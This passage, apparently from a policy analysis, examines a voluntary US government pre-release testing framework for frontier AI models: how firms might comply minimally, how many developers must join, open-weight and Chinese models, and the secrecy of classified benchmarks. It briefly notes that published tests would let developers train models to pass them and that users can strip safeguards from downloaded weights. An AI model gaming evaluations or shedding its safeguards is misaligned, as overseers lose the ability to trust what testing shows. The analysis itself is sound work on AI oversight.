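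If the firms joined because taking part required little of them, the testing would probably shrink before anyone leaves. The June order asks for up to 30 days of access, so a firm could hand over a finished model three days before launch and still be taking part. It could also provide the version with full safeguards, from which evaluators would learn less, or argue that an update is too minor to count as a new model. Open withdrawals would come later, probably from firms with a close rival that released its model without waiting. If customers switch quickly to whichever model comes out first, each withdrawal would increase the number of customers the remaining participants could lose.

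Four dates for each model would help to distinguish the readings: when the testers got access, when they reported, when the firm changed the model, and when the firm released it. Outsiders can't see these dates because of the August framework's secrecy. A firm can truthfully announce that it works with the government whether it submits a model a month before release or the night before.

### How many developers must take part

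Whether five developers are enough depends on the harm that testing is meant to prevent. Suppose six developers each release one strong model, and testing cuts a model's chance of causing a disaster to 2 percent. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster if an untested model has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and if it has a 90 percent chance.

| Models tested | Untested models are 10% likely to cause a disaster | Untested models are 90% likely |
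|---|---|---|
| None of six | 47% | Almost 100% |
| Five of six | 19% | 91% |
| All six | 11% | 11% |
| All six, plus one untested model from a seventh developer | 20% | 91% |

In the middle column, five participants achieve most of what six could. This is close to the linear case, in which every test helps and one holdout takes away little of the benefit of the others' tests. The right-hand column is close to the weakest-effort case, in which a single untested model undoes nearly all the benefit. Pressing Meta to join would then matter a great deal, but it would achieve almost nothing if a developer abroad released an equally dangerous model untested. The calculation assumes the chances are independent. But if the same criminals could misuse any of the models, one untested model might be all they needed.

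Developers that publish their models' weights matter most in the right-hand column. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable, and users can remove its safeguards. CAISI does not need a developer's consent to examine weights that anyone can download, and it has evaluated models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek this way. Such testing can warn the public, but it happens too late to prevent the release.

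Chinese competition widens this gap. In July 2026, reporter.gr described Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, as close to the leading US models on independent benchmarks and ahead of them on some. Moonshot had let anyone download earlier models. If a model of that quality could cause the harm that CAISI tests for, the industry would still be exposed even if every US firm participated. Those firms would also face delays that their foreign rivals avoid, a concern that David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, raised when Moonshot presented the model.

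Low participation matters much less if the main benefit of testing is knowledge. Evaluators need access to a few of the strongest models to work out how to measure, say, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They can then use the same method on any other model they can access. Two participants may have been enough to start that work in 2024, and a fifth adds less than the second did. Meta's absence would matter little, unless its models had abilities or weaknesses that the others lacked.

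A testing method can help other developers only if it reaches them. CAISI could spread what it learns through its work with industry on best practices, but the classified benchmarks in the August framework cannot be shared in the same way. Publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But secrecy leaves firms outside the framework with less to copy, so more of them would have to submit models directly for the public to get the same protection.
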